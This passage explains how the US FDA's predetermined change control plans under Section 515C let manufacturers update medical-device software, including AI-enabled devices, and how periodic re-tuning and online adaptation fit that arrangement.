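The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, including software that counts as a device. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

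The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. It covers both changes that people install and changes that software makes automatically. Periodic re-tuning fits this well, because the manufacturer can specify the test data and the pass mark in advance and repeat the same procedure for each update. Online adaptation can fit only if the manufacturer can specify and test the kinds of change beforehand. The manufacturer could do this for a device that adjusts an alarm threshold within a fixed range, but would struggle to do it for an agent that writes new treatment advice after each patient.
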